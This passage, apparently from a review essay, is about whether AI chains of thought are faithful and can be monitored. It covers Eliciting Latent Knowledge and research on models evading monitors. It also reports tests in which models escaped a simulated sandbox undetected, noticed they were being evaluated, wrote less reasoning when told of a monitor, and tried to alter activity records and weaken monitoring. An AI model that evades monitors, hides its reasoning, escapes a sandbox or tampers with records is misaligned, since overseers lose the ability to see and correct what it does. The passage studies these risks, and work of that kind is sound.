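Changed questions sometimes help, and Counterfactual Simulation Training catches omissions this way, but only if somebody thinks to change the thing that really mattered.

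Predicting a model's answers from its stated reasons cannot show that those reasons are false if the real ones lead to the same answers. Barez and colleagues also recount what Lindsey's team found when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough lookup, something near 36 plus something near 60, with a more exact calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits. That account is false, but someone who believed it would correctly predict 96 for 37 + 59, and would go on predicting correctly unless the two methods disagreed on some unfamiliar sum.

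I(P;A|C) and the other scores cannot rule out that a model chose its answer before writing its reasoning, but the difficulty of the task can. To choose first, the model must be able to find the answer without writing, and on a long enough problem it cannot. Lanham and colleagues measure this ability by cutting the chain short and asking for an answer at once. A correct early answer shows that the model could have chosen first, though not that it did. Difficulty does not rule out choosing first when an answer has been suggested to the model, because the model can adopt that answer without working it out.

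### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, studies a closely related problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of the AI, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal. The predictor would need to represent the theft to forecast the picture, but a person looking at the screen would not know the diamond was gone.

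The obvious plan is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the correct answers in cases they understand. Two different reporters do equally well on this training data. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor's internal state indicates is true, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the camera footage and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and nobody can supply correct labels for those cases.

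Christiano and colleagues tried many remedies and looked for a counterexample to each. Better-informed labellers, perhaps with AI assistance, would expose a simulator of ordinary people, but training could then produce a simulator of better-informed people, which would still fail wherever the predictor knew more than they did. Penalising complexity would help if translating were simpler than simulating a person, but it might not be if the predictor's concepts were very unlike ours. Penalising computing time would help if translating were faster, and it probably would be when the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor's picture of the world is rich enough, translating it could take longer than simulating a person. Checking a reporter's answers for consistency with each other would not catch a simulator of a consistent person.

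In 2022 Christiano and Xu reviewed proposals submitted for a prize. One was to reward a reporter for giving answers that helped a second AI do some task, on the theory that only true answers would be useful. In the counterexample, a reporter could tell people what they expected to hear and hide the useful information in the details of its wording. This is the relabelling problem again, and an information reward alone would not penalize it.

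The parallel with chains of thought is fairly close. A chain that states what drove the answer corresponds to the translator, and one that states what a reader would accept as a good reason corresponds to the simulator. Training without a verifier removes the reader, so nothing in the objective directly favours plausible reasons over real ones. But nothing in the objective makes the model use words with their usual meanings either. Bringing back a reader would fix the meanings, but the objective could then favour plausible reasons again.

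Faithful reasoning is in one respect an easier problem than the diamond, because anyone can remove the professor from the prompt and see whether the answer changes, whereas no one can check for the diamond if every sensor might be wrong. Guo and colleagues got their labels from comparisons like this. Their model's explanations mostly followed its current behaviour rather than the old labels, which looks more like translation than imitation of the training data. But the method covers only causes that someone can vary.

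In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so a counterexample only had to be possible to rule out a proposal. They did not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and they left the problem open.

### When the model has to write

The best reason for optimism comes from experiments in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. It distinguishes chains that rationalise an answer the model could have given anyway from chains that are part of the computation. Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier tests in which models had behaved badly without showing it in their reasoning, but made the bad behaviour too hard for the models to manage without writing out the steps. The models' reasoning about the bad behaviour then appeared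 in the chain, where a monitor could see it.

Emmons and colleagues then tested whether models could evade a monitor on purpose. The models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor. The researchers concluded that monitoring gives substantial but fallible protection, which developers would have to maintain.

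This partly answers the deciding-first argument for any task the model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. The model can still leave a small influence out of the reasoning it needs to write, as happened with the patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' medical cases.

The protection also depends on models being unable to do the task without writing out their reasoning and being bad at controlling what they write, and both of these could change.

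### Control over the wording

In March 2026 the second of these looked secure. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. Among current frontier models, the share of chains that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their chains that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The underlying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, also found that models follow instructions less well in their reasoning than in their outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome".

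Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

Even then, models varied in how much control they had over their chains of thought. The Decoder gives the range in the paper as 0.1% to 36.1%, and the top score is well above OpenAI's ceiling for current models. Cheng wrote in autumn 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model, and that nobody had known because the benchmark did not exist when Google released it. Following an instruction about wording is also only a proxy for what matters, which is whether a model could hide its reasoning when it had reason to. OpenAI acknowledged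 this, and added that low control would not guarantee monitorability, since training directly on the chain of thought could damage monitorability in other ways.

By November, OpenAI's researchers had become less confident. Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues studied how a model's control over its chain of thought, and its ability to answer without one, change throughout training. They found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase control, whereas the March result for Olmo showed the opposite effect for reinforcement learning. Both results can be true if the effect depends on what the reinforcement learning rewards, since long training on mathematics does not reward a model for continuing to follow instructions about style, while other kinds of training might. Either way, developers cannot count on reinforcement learning to keep control low.

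### Answering without writing

The same study found that some changes to a model's architecture improve its reasoning without a chain of thought, and so does lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they become more intelligent.

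The link between lower perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought weakens the hope that pretraining will keep reasoning honest. The same next-token training that gives words their human meanings also aims to lower perplexity. People often write down a result without the steps that led to it, so a model that predicts their text well may have to do those steps silently. This may partly explain the link, but it could also arise because the models with the lowest perplexity are better in many ways at once. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) makes the stronger claim that improving perplexity consistently increases ability without a chain of thought, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

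Changes in architecture can also raise the limit on unwritten steps. According to the same post, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through some layers repeatedly. More passes allow more unwritten steps, so the model has to write out less of a long calculation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured the change while testing models before release. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) described in *Loss of Oversight* how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

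*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that has seen thousands of similar problems may not need many steps to solve one that takes a student a long time.

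A separate set of tests weakens that objection. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader collection of tasks and estimates the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly every task in the collection. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need many sequential steps, where the limit on silent reasoning should restrict it most. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

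In its model card for Astra, as quoted by The Stack, OpenAI also reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models.

Training without a verifier loses some help when models can solve hard problems silently. Viteri and colleagues relied on such problems to make their model do its work in writing. A model that can solve them silently can choose its answer before it writes the chain, and the objective will give it the same score either way. CoT Gradient and the masks do not prevent this either, because they act on the direct link between the prompt and the answer, while the early choice reaches the answer through the chain, as they require.

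### How far the protection still holds

AISI also tested whether models could control the wording of their reasoning, by telling them to leave out specified content. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. There are no figures on how often the models would do this without being told to.

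In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer, unnamed model. Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Because the monitor never saw the reasoning, the result doesn't show whether that reasoning was faithful, but it does show that monitoring actions is not an adequate substitute for readable reasoning.

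There are also signs that models take account of who is reading. In one pre-release test, Mythos considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. If a model writes differently when observed, tests of faithfulness, which are already unreliable, become harder to interpret, because a good result might hold only during testing.

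Other findings are more reassuring and fit what Emmons and colleagues would predict. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.
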